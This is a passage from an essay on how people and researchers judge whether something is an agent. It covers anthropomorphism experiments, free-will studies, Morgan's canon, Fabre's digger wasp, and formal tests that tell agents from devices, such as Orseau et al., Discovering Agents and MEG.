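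Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the connection in several ways. In most of their studies, they asked people how far a device had qualities such as a mind of its own, intentions, consciousness and emotions. The table gives four of the studies. In the last column, *r* is a correlation or similar measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and *d* is a difference in standard deviations.

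| What differed | Participants | Average anthropomorphism rating | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people's own computers gave trouble | Two samples of students, 49 and 63 | Not applicable | *r* = 0.52 for "a mind of its own"; *r* = 0.34 for beliefs and desires |
| Whether descriptions made gadgets unpredictable or predictable | 32 | 2.02 against 1.69, out of 7 | *d* = 1.03 |
| Whether a robot's yes-or-no answers were evenly mixed, mostly yes or mostly no | 55 museum visitors | 1.87 against 1.57 and 1.26, out of 5 | *r* = 0.34 for evenly mixed against the other two |
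| Whether people had to predict a robot's next action, with $1 for each correct answer | 63 | 2.20 against 1.65, out of 7 | *d* = 0.56 |

All four results go in the predicted direction, but the ratings are very low. The bottom of each scale was 1 ("not at all"), so most participants evidently thought that the gadgets and robots had little or no mind. The *d* of 1.03 for the gadgets also overstates the difference. The averages differ by only a third of a point, which is about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings.

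Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 people as they rated the gadgets. A region at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was more active for the unpredictable ones. People use this region when they think about other people's minds, so Waytz and colleagues suggest that the participants were not just speaking metaphorically. But they acknowledge that the region is also involved in reward and in noticing mistaken predictions. Its activity rose and fell with that of other areas involved in thinking about minds, which strengthens their case, but this is still indirect evidence of what the participants believed.

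These experiments varied how predictable a device was, which is different from how much people knew about its mechanism. One device was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In the predictable description, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on the sleeper when someone presses snooze. In the unpredictable description, it may do either. Neither description explains how Clocky works. A rolled die is unpredictable even though people know roughly why it lands as it does, and a quartz watch is very predictable even to people who have no idea what is inside it.

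The museum visitors' ratings also suggest that predictability and understanding are different. Those who got evenly mixed answers rated the robot as less predictable, but did not feel they understood its thought process any less. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.04. Waytz and colleagues suggest that the visitors may have interpreted the question about understanding differently than the researchers intended, or that the two really are distinct here.

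All the museum visitors were talking to the same kind of program, which ignored their questions and answered yes or no at random in fixed proportions. The program's actual complexity hardly varied, so complexity can't explain why some visitors saw more of a mind in it. They might have imagined a more complex mechanism behind the mixed answers, but nobody asked them whether they did.

The experiment with payments bears most directly on whether agency depends on the observer. Everyone watched the same six video clips of the same robot, so neither the robot nor what people knew about it differed between the groups. Those who had a reason to predict the robot's behaviour rated it as having more of a mind. However, the payments may have raised their opinion of the robot in general, because they also rated it slightly higher for qualities such as usefulness and strength. The mental ratings did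 not rise significantly more than these other ratings.

Later evidence for the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo is mixed. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated research from 2008 that had linked loneliness to anthropomorphism. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone saw the results. According to Peer Community In, the site that reviewed it, they did not replicate the original findings. They did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they thought the gadgets were less controllable. This fits the work of Waytz and colleagues, although it is only a correlation.

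### Psychological and neural explanations of the same decision

Other experiments vary the explanation itself. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias asked people to imagine a planet, Erta, whose inhabitants are much like us. In one version, psychologists have discovered that Ertans' thoughts, desires and plans completely cause all their decisions, and that earlier events and their present situation completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. In the other, neuroscientists have discovered the same about processes in Ertans' brains.

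*Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (Cova and Kitano, 2014) reports the results, which Nahmias first published in 2006. When the explanation was psychological, 72% of 25 participants said that Ertans could act of their own free will, compared with 18% of 22 when it was neural. The corresponding figures for whether Ertans deserve credit or blame were 77% and 19%.

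The groups were small, and the usual calculation puts the true difference in the answers about free will between about 30 and 78 percentage points. The difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran repeated the comparison in 2007 with 1,124 undergraduates, and Cova and Kitano report that the result was replicated.

In both versions, scientists have found a complete cause of every decision. If people denied free will simply because someone had fully explained a decision, both versions should have had the same effect. Nahmias argues in *Determinism vs. Reductionism* (2006) that people fear a certain kind of reductive or mechanistic description, not the idea that earlier events determine what we do.

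Nahmias and Dylan Murray later proposed that neural descriptions lead people to think that the brain bypasses the mind, so that the Ertan's thoughts and wishes make no difference to a decision caused by brain processes. They tested the idea on 249 people, using other stories about fully determined worlds. Participants who denied free will were much more likely to think that what people in such a world think and want has no effect on what they do. This is a correlation, so some of them may have decided first that nobody was free and then agreed with whatever seemed to support that.

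The same idea might explain a puzzling result from Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including decisions. Most participants (86%) said that nobody there could be morally responsible, but 72% said that a particular man there who burns down his house to kill his family was fully responsible. The story shows the man's plan leading to the deaths, which makes it harder to think that his mind had nothing to do with them.

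Felipe De Brigard and his colleagues found no difference between psychological and neural causes in judgments of responsibility. They told 60 students about Dennis, who punches a jogger because an illness makes him uncontrollably aggressive. Some students read that the illness was psychological and others that it was neurological. Both groups rated his responsibility at an average of 3.8 out of 7. Cova and Kitano reply that a psychological illness is not one of Dennis's reasons for hitting anyone, so both versions explain his action mechanistically. Their reply is plausible, though they made it after the result was known.

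A neural explanation does not always make people deny free will. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that when researchers described in detail a brain scanner that could perfectly predict decisions, most people did not think it would be impossible to build or that it would rule out free will. Some scientists and philosophers expect most people to think both. People's answers may depend on whether they think the scanner is detecting the person's reasons or something that replaces them.

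These experiments are about free will and responsibility, which require more than agency. Someone could deny that an Ertan is free and still think that the Ertan acts, just as we can say that a spider walks without blaming it for where it goes. The results also don't fit the complexity hypothesis or the opacity hypothesis very well. Participants learned that causes existed but almost nothing about how they worked, and the mechanism sounded no simpler in one version than in the other. The versions differed in whether the explanation included the person's own thoughts and desires.

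### Robots and language models

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 adults in the United States about ChatGPT, and about two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it had conscious experiences. Those who used it more often were generally more inclined to think so, which suggests that frequent users of an AI system do not necessarily see less of a mind in it. But frequent users may know no more than anyone else about how a language model works, and people who see a mind in ChatGPT may also want to use it more.

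An experiment could separate complexity from opacity by showing everyone the same conversation with a language model and varying what they read beforehand. One group could read that the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Another could read about the billions of adjustable numbers inside it and how they interact. A third could read an equally long text about the company's offices. The first two texts would both be accurate and reduce opacity, but the first would make the model sound simple and the second would make it sound complex.

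If people see agency in a system because it is opaque, both explanations should make them see less. If they see agency because the system is complex, the explanation that describes billions of numbers should have a smaller effect, or even make them see more. Telling people that a model "only predicts the next word" cannot distinguish these possibilities, and neither could opening the clockwork mouse.

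### Morgan's canon

Scientists who study animals worried about anthropomorphism long before psychologists began to measure it. In the 1880s George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, collected stories of clever animals and often explained them by reasoning like our own. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan thought such stories needed much more caution. In 1894 he proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one lower on the psychological scale.

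Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, shows why the rule is useful. Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and a visitor might well have thought that he understood how it worked. But Morgan had watched him learn. Tony liked to look out at the road between the railings, and one day he happened to lift the latch with his head and the gate swung open. He took about three weeks to stop trying the wrong gaps and go straight to the right one. Trial and error with gradual improvement was enough to explain the trick.

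Morgan defended his canon on evolutionary grounds. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so an animal can have the lower without the higher, and we need a reason to think that it has both. People often treat the canon as a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan pointed out that the simplest explanation of what a dog does may be that it thinks as we do, and that simplicity doesn't make an explanation true. He later added that the canon allows us to explain behaviour by a higher faculty if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

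Heider and Simmel's film suggests another defence of the warning against anthropomorphism. If people see jealousy in cardboard shapes, a rule that makes them look for a less human explanation may correct their bias. But the correction can go too far. In the gadget experiment by Waytz and colleagues, participants were told to answer literally and gave ratings close to the bottom of the scale. People may easily get the impression that something has a mind without concluding, on reflection, that it does, and scientists usually publish their considered judgements.

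*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues against always preferring the simpler explanation. Experimental results often fit two explanations equally well, one of which credits the animal with planning or an understanding of other minds. The article argues that the explanation crediting the animal with these abilities should not have to meet a higher standard just because it seems more complex, and that evidence about the animal's evolution and way of life should help to decide between the two.

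Even if we accept the canon, it only helps us choose between explanations of what an animal does. Tony still opened the gate in order to get out. He had found the method by accident, so he probably didn't understand the latch, but that doesn't show that he wasn't an agent.

### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known warning against crediting an animal with foresight concerns a digger wasp, *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and takes it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in.

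In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside her burrow, she came out, brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. Philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, made the story famous. In the usual telling, the wasp's apparent foresight is a fixed routine that she can't escape.

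The philosopher Fred Keijzer reread the original reports in 2013 and found that the results had never been so clear. Fabre had also tried the experiment on another group of wasps, and after two or three interruptions they pulled the cricket in without another inspection. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham also saw a wasp change its routine after several interruptions. Later experiments, the last published in 1985, gave mixed results too. Many writers had repeated the story of the forty inspections without mentioning the wasps that behaved differently.

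*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* calls behaviour flexible only if experience can change the rules that govern it during the animal's life. A wasp that stops inspecting after three interruptions seems to meet this standard, but that doesn't show that she foresaw anything. She might have habituated to whatever prompts an inspection, as a slime mould habituates to quinine. Morgan's canon would favour that explanation unless there is evidence against it.

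The repeated inspections may not be stupid, either. A parasite might enter the burrow while the wasp is fetching the cricket, and naturalists rarely move a wasp's prey in the wild. An observer who knew nothing about wasps could easily mistake a reasonable precaution for a fault.

Even if every wasp did repeat the routine for ever, she would still be finding the cricket and bringing it back to the entrance each time Fabre moved it. Frankfurt would count this as correcting for interference, since Fabre's moving the cricket doesn't explain why it returned. The repetition that seemed to show the wasp was a machine is therefore also evidence that her movements were purposive. It counts against foresight, and perhaps against intelligence, but not against her being the source of her own goal-directed behaviour.

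Nobody had discovered the wasp's internal mechanism either. Fabre only watched what she did and found that a short rule seemed to predict it. If that is why people stopped crediting her with "foresight", they were responding to how simple her behaviour looked, not to new knowledge of her nervous system.

### Denying likeness

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists often make the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism, which he called anthropodenial: the refusal to recognise human-like traits in other animals. Young chimpanzees make hoarse, panting sounds when someone tickles them, and adults may put their mouths together after a fight. A cautious scientist might describe this as "vocalised panting" and "mouth-to-mouth contact", while de Waal would call it laughing and kissing.

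He argued that a cautious, simple explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour may require a more complicated evolutionary history. Humans and chimpanzees have a fairly recent common ancestor. If the two species do the same thing in similar circumstances, it takes fewer assumptions to suppose that they inherited the same psychology than that each evolved a different one with the same result.

The argument is much weaker for distant relatives. A wasp's last common ancestor with us lived more than half a billion years ago, so similar behaviour could easily have evolved separately. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* proposes different evidence for such cases. If several unrelated groups of animals with the same traits and surroundings have evolved the same mental abilities, then finding those traits and surroundings in another group gives some reason to expect the abilities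 too. But this reasoning applies only to organisms with an evolutionary history, so it doesn't extend to a robot that copies human laughter, which has neither our ancestors nor our past environments.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified another source of error, which he calls anthropofabulation. People compare what animals do with an inflated picture of human thought, so the animals do badly. Humans follow associations and habits for much of the day, but people making this comparison assume that humans reason explicitly about causes and other minds while animals merely follow associations and habits.

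In a puzzle called the trap tube, an animal has to use a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a hole. When experimenters turned the tube over so that the hole was at the top and harmless, a capuchin monkey that had learned to avoid the trap kept avoiding it. This seemed to show that the monkey didn't understand the tube. In 2005 Francisco Silva and his colleagues gave adult humans similar problems, and many of them also avoided a harmless trap. They surely knew that food doesn't fall upwards, so the monkey's avoidance of the trap doesn't show by itself that it lacked this knowledge.

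Scientists may also change the standard when an animal meets it. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* reports that researchers stopped treating learning as a mark of intelligence after they found that honeybees learn very quickly. The article quotes Lars Chittka and his colleagues, who accept that there may be good reasons not to equate fast learning with intelligence but say that the fact that humans don't come top should not be one of them.

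De Waal and Buckner show that caution has drawbacks too, but not that animals usually have the abilities that cautious scientists deny them. How serious it is to wrongly attribute or deny an ability depends on what we want to know and what we will do with the answer, but these do not affect whether Tony understood the latch.

### What a simple mechanism rules out

Discovering the mechanism behind an action often makes it look less like something an agent does. But if having a mechanism ruled out agency, there would be no human agents. A neuroscientist could trace every nerve signal and muscle contraction as someone raises an arm to vote, and this would not show that the person hadn't voted.

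Even a simple mechanism doesn't rule out agency, because people use simple mechanisms to do things that are clearly their own. A cricketer who runs to catch a high ball doesn't seem to calculate where it will land. Much of the evidence suggests that fielders run so that their view of the ball keeps changing steadily, which brings them to the right place. A small robot can follow a similar rule. The fielder is still trying to catch the ball, and would stop if the umpire called the players in.

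The rule does refute the idea that the fielder works out the ball's path in advance. Similarly, Tony's three weeks of trial and error are evidence that he didn't understand the latch, and a fixed routine would be evidence that the wasp lacks foresight. Each explanation accounts for the action without a particular ability that we had thought necessary.

Sometimes agency requires the missing ability. The clockwork mouse fails Frankfurt's test because its spring cannot correct its course. The spring's simplicity does not explain the failure, because the valve that keeps a water tank full is also very simple and does correct for disturbances.

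Bennett's argument against attributing thoughts to a thermostat is still good, and it may also apply to a wasp with only one routine. But it does not refute the weaker claim that the wasp guides her own movements, since even the shortest account of her routine has to include her bringing the cricket back.

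## Formal tests for telling agents from other systems

In his thermostat argument, Bennett compares a mechanical explanation with one in terms of thoughts and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general account of agency on such comparisons, and researchers have since turned parts of it into tests with definite answers.

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do, such as which move a chess computer will make next. He called them stances.

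- On the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the computer's circuits.
- On the design stance, we assume that the computer works as its designers intended, and follow the steps of its program.
- On the intentional stance, we assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and we look for a good move.

The third method is by far the quickest, and for most people it is the only practical one. On Dennett's view, a system is an agent if treating it as one helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies. "It switches the heating on when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room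 at the right temperature" are about equally simple and predict much the same thing.

This seems to make agency depend on who is doing the predicting. Beings who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance. Dennett answered that they would still miss a pattern that is really there. They could predict that a woman will take the bus home, but not see that she would have walked if the bus had not come. For Dennett, then, the test is whether the stance is useful to an observer, but its usefulness depends partly on facts about the woman.

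### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare the physical and intentional stances, leaving out the design stance. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal and assume that it pursues that goal more or less rationally. A system can be described both ways, so they ask how well each description predicts what the system did.

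Let *x* be the inputs a system has received and *y* the outputs it has produced. *M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of those outputs if the system is a device. It is an average over many possible devices, weighted by how plausible each was to begin with. *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the corresponding average over possible agents. If we start by thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

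P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*) / (*M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*) + *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*)).

Suppose a dot on a screen moves towards a lamp on its right five times in a row. In one device model, the dot moves right with probability 0.9 each time, and in one agent model, it moves towards the lamp with the same probability. Both models give the five moves a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, so the evidence doesn't favour either.

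We then put the lamp on the left, and the dot moves left five times. The agent model again gives these moves a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, but the device model gives them only 0.1<sup>5</sup>. The evidence now favours the agent model by (0.9/0.1)<sup>5</sup> = 9<sup>5</sup>, or 59,049 to 1. Recording more moves with the lamp on the right would never have separated the two models.

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small simulated maze containing four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one of the balloons as its goal and sometimes made mistakes. Each possible device responded only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4<sup>24</sup> possible devices, or about 280 trillion. The odds in the table follow from the fits that Orseau and colleagues report.

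| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least tens of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

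The triangle that took a roundabout route gets higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. Its journey was longer and most of its steps still fitted the goal, so more evidence built up. The odds measure how sure we should be that the agent description is better, not how good the triangle was at reaching balloons. The random triangle is probably classed as a device only because the formula has no third option.

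The result for one further journey depends heavily on which models we allow. The triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. If agents can change their goals, this path favours the agent description by about 700 trillion to 1. If each agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the same path favours the device description by about a trillion to 1.

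### A better device

The lamp example has the same weakness. Suppose we add a second device that compares the brightness on its two sides and moves toward the brighter one with probability 0.9. It contains only a rule for climbing a light gradient and has no goal.

| Model | Five moves right, lamp on the right | Five moves left, lamp on the left | All ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that moves right | 0.59 | 0.00001 | 0.000006 |
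| Agent that moves towards the lamp | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Device that climbs the light gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The agent model no longer has an advantage. (If we split the devices' initial probability equally between them, the formula still favours the agent by about 2 to 1, but only because half of that probability went to a bad model.) We could try to distinguish the two remaining models by adding a screen, so that the dot has to move into darker areas to get round it and reach the lamp. If the dot managed this, somebody could propose a third device with a rule for going round screens.

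These numbers illustrate the opacity hypothesis. An observer who has never thought of a gradient-climbing device will be almost certain that the dot is an agent. She stops being certain when she learns of the mechanism, although nothing about the dot has changed.

Complexity can also affect the result through the weights. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a model whose description is *n* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves it. If the gradient-climber takes ten more bits to describe than the goal does, its weight is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times smaller. The odds then favour the agent model by about 1,000 to 1, and they stay near that figure however long we watch. The test can therefore favour an agent model over a very long mechanical description, even when we know every detail of the device. Their example is the neural network that proposed moves in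 the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is mostly an enormous list of numbers, so it is much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

This advantage is limited too. If the set of devices includes every possible computer program, it includes one that works out how to achieve a given goal. Any agent can then be redescribed as that program plus a goal, which adds only the fixed length of the program to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then nearly everything might look like an agent, because their agent models are not penalised for time spent planning. They suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. This may be sensible, but nothing about the system under study justifies doubling the penalty rather than tripling it.

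### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of comparison is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as an agent trying to stop it would, so its behaviour fits that goal perfectly. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt to block it.

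"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt what they do if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

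0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it steps left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that we make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should step left in order to slide right. If it does, the way it chooses depends on what its choices bring about.

Two further interventions show what the mouse wants. If we make the cheese equally easy to get from every square, a mouse that wants cheese should stop responding to the ice, because the mouse's position mattered only as a way to reach the cheese. If we make the mouse's step have no effect at all, the mouse should also stop responding to where the cheese usually is. If its steps still changed with the cheese's usual location, they would be changing for some reason other than their effects.

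To test the dot in this way, we would have to reverse its controls, so that whatever used to move it right now moves it left. Moving the lamp is not enough, because one unchanging rule ("go to the brighter side") covers both positions. With the controls reversed, a simple gradient-climber would head away from the lamp and keep going, while a dot that adapted would start approaching the lamp again after some mistakes. The causal test can therefore separate two systems that tied in the comparison of models.

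A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to programs that stop learning after training.

*E. coli* may be a similar case. If an experimenter reversed the signal that makes its runs longer, a single cell would presumably swim away from food for the rest of its life, but natural selection might restore the original response over many generations. The cell would fail the test alone but might pass if it were considered together with the selection that shaped it. Dretske and Millikan also rely on history, but they use it to explain why a movement belongs to an animal or serves a purpose, whereas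 here the history becomes part of the agent. A single spider does better than a single cell, because a spider that loses a leg changes how it uses the others, which is a small adaptation to a change in what its movements do.

The test is hard to apply in practice because the system must be able to find out about the change. We can tell a person that the controls work backwards, but an animal such as a mouse has to learn this from repeated trials, and may fail the test only because it learns slowly. Kenton and colleagues admit that complete precision would take infinitely many trials.

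They also prove that their method identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best option and that nothing except an agent's decisions adapts for the sake of its effects. The second assumption is close to what a sceptic would dispute, so the proof shows that the method works if the definition is right, but does not support the definition itself.

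### How goal-directed is it?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prefer a measure that comes in degrees, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, MEG is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, we first need to know what pursuing a goal would look like at different levels of skill. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes either towards it or away from it, and that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues choose the pattern of choices that is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume anything more about the mouse. In this case, the probability of going towards the cheese is

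*e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *e*<sup>−β</sup>),

where β stands for how rational the mouse is. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably. We then find the value of β that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare that prediction with chance:

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of each choice) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of options. (If there are several decisions in a row, we add up their scores.) For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average logarithm of that prediction is −0.50, and for random guessing it is −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

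A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so a beetle that can do nothing against the current has no goal-directedness towards the place where it washes up. The score also depends on how hard a goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 40 squares, where a program had to reach a goal square while a wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The best possible route scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 21.4 when it was two, because more routes reach a larger goal by accident. The measure partly answers DiFrisco and Gawne's objection that death and staying near the ground would count as goals, because an animal gains no score for reaching a state that it will reach whatever it does.

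Surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

MEG is also limited because it compares the goal with chance but not with a rival mechanism. A dot that always moves right gets the full 0.69 per move for approaching the lamp, as long as the lamp stays on the right. If the lamp is on the left half the time, the same dot scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores can change with the circumstances, and that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice takes them into different surroundings.

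The score also depends on what we measure. If we count a system's own movements as its possible goals, anything that moves in a fully regular way counts as perfectly goal-directed, because making those movements can be treated as its goal. If we leave out what the system is actually pursuing, the score may be far too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence against it.

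MacDermott and colleagues find a similar dependence in the causal test. Kenton and colleagues require the investigator to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is, and others as ordinary events, such as where the mouse ends up. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without these labels, but that the test identifies an agent only in the labelled version.

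### Does every verdict need a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency into four conditions and argue that applying each one requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

- An agent must be separate from its surroundings, so we have to choose a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.
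- An agent must be the source of its actions, so we have to choose which causes to include. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their own test is relative to the choice of variables.
- An agent must have goals, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
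- An agent must adapt, so we have to decide which changes count. A system that follows a fixed rule does different things when its inputs differ, but always does the same thing when they are the same. We can call it adaptive for the first reason or deny that it is for the second.

The third point is the strongest. For any system, some goal fits everything it does, and indifference between all outcomes fits every system equally well. Dennett, Taylor and Rosenblueth's group all faced a version of this problem. Orseau and colleagues solve it with a list of goals and weights, and MacDermott and colleagues solve it by choosing which outcomes to measure. Both solutions require someone to make these choices before the test begins.

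The first point is less convincing for organisms. Barandiaran and his colleagues would say that a bacterium draws its own boundary by building a membrane. Biehl also tried to find boundaries without drawing them by hand. He defined an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, half a living animal is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also meet this definition, so it identifies possible agents, not only actual ones, and Biehl did not define the pursuit of goals. His definition still requires a list of variables to describe the world, but given that list, the pattern determines the boundary.

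The comparison with physics is also limited, because Abel and colleagues have no rules for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. Physics has such rules for speed. A passenger on a train is still relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who knows one figure and the speed of the train can work out the other, so nobody concludes that speed is a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical and that they have yet to define frames mathematically.

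Their detailed claims are also more cautious than their conclusion. They say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that there "exist cases" in which the source of an action depends on the variables chosen. These claims allow for systems that get the same verdict in every frame anyone would seriously use. The spider and the drifting beetle may well be such systems, though the dot that climbs a light gradient is clearly not.

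### Looking inside

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". This is a reason to hope that Abel and colleagues are wrong, but not an argument against any of their four points.

Kagan and colleagues think outward performance is an unreliable basis for inferring agency. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems can do equally well at a task for very different reasons. They instead propose a condition on how a system processes information, and they use it to divide systems into three classes.

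| Class | How the output *R* depends on the input *I* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R*(*t*) = α(*t*)·*I*(*t*) | The system passes the input on, perhaps stronger or weaker, and keeps no memory of it |
| II | *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] | The system transforms the input, and its response can depend on past inputs, but the rule *T* stays the same |
| III | *R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T*<sub>*t*</sub>[*I*<sub>*t*</sub>], and *T*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>) | The rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done |

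Each equation also has a term for random error. Under this proposal, being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent.

The poker player is a weak argument for looking inside, since we could also discover her skill by watching more games. The demonstrations by Kagan and colleagues don't really look inside either. They simulated a thermostat-like switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They then fed each one a repeating signal and plotted its output against its input, which can be done without knowing how the device works inside. The switch produced straight lines, the ordinary memristor produced a loop that it retraced in every cycle, and the self-adjusting one produced a loop that gradually drifted.

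The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in Class II. The boundary between Classes II and III is even less clear. In Class III, the rule *T* changes, but the rule *G* that changes it does not. If we count the current *T* as part of the system's internal state, the system has a more complicated state and a fixed rule, which is the description of Class II. In *E. coli*, we can treat the methyl groups on the receptors as a memory of recent conditions or as a change in how the cell responds to sugar. The chemistry is the same either way, so this is very similar to the choice that Abel and colleagues describe in their fourth point.

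Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a test that inspects a system's internal states. Active inference is a theory from neurobiology in which a system has a probabilistic model of the world and chooses actions that it expects to bring about preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. Researchers can identify which variables in such a model represent beliefs and which represent preferences, and trace how they lead to an action. Wilson and colleagues add a measure called empowerment, which is how much information the system's actions carry about what it expects to observe next. If the system expects to see the same thing whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. They use this measure to distinguish low, intermediate and high agency in a simulated maze with cheese, an electric shock and a cue.

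| Test | What the investigator does | Does it look inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Compares how well goals and input-output rules predict what the system did | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Changes the effects of the system's actions and observes whether it adapts | No, though it draws conclusions about how the system chooses |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Measures how far a goal improves on random guessing | No, though they hope to apply it to the internal states of neural networks |
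| Kagan and colleagues | Looks for memory, and for rules that change with the system's activity | In principle, but their demonstrations use only inputs and outputs |
| Wilson and colleagues | Traces an action back to beliefs and preferences in a model | Yes, if the system is built like the model |

Wilson and colleagues follow Davidson in requiring that beliefs and desires cause an agent's actions. They also require that an observer be able to explain the actions by those beliefs and desires. This reverses the opacity hypothesis, because on this view learning how a system works can help to show that it is an agent, provided that the explanation includes beliefs and preferences. Nahmias found something similar in ordinary judgements about free will in his experiments with the Ertans.

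The requirement is easy to check in a system built from labelled beliefs and preferences. A spider has no such labels, so researchers would have to fit a model to its movements and inspect the beliefs in that model, which might not correspond to anything in the spider. Even in *E. coli*, where biologists know the parts, someone would have to decide whether the number of methyl groups is a belief about how much sugar there was a few seconds ago.

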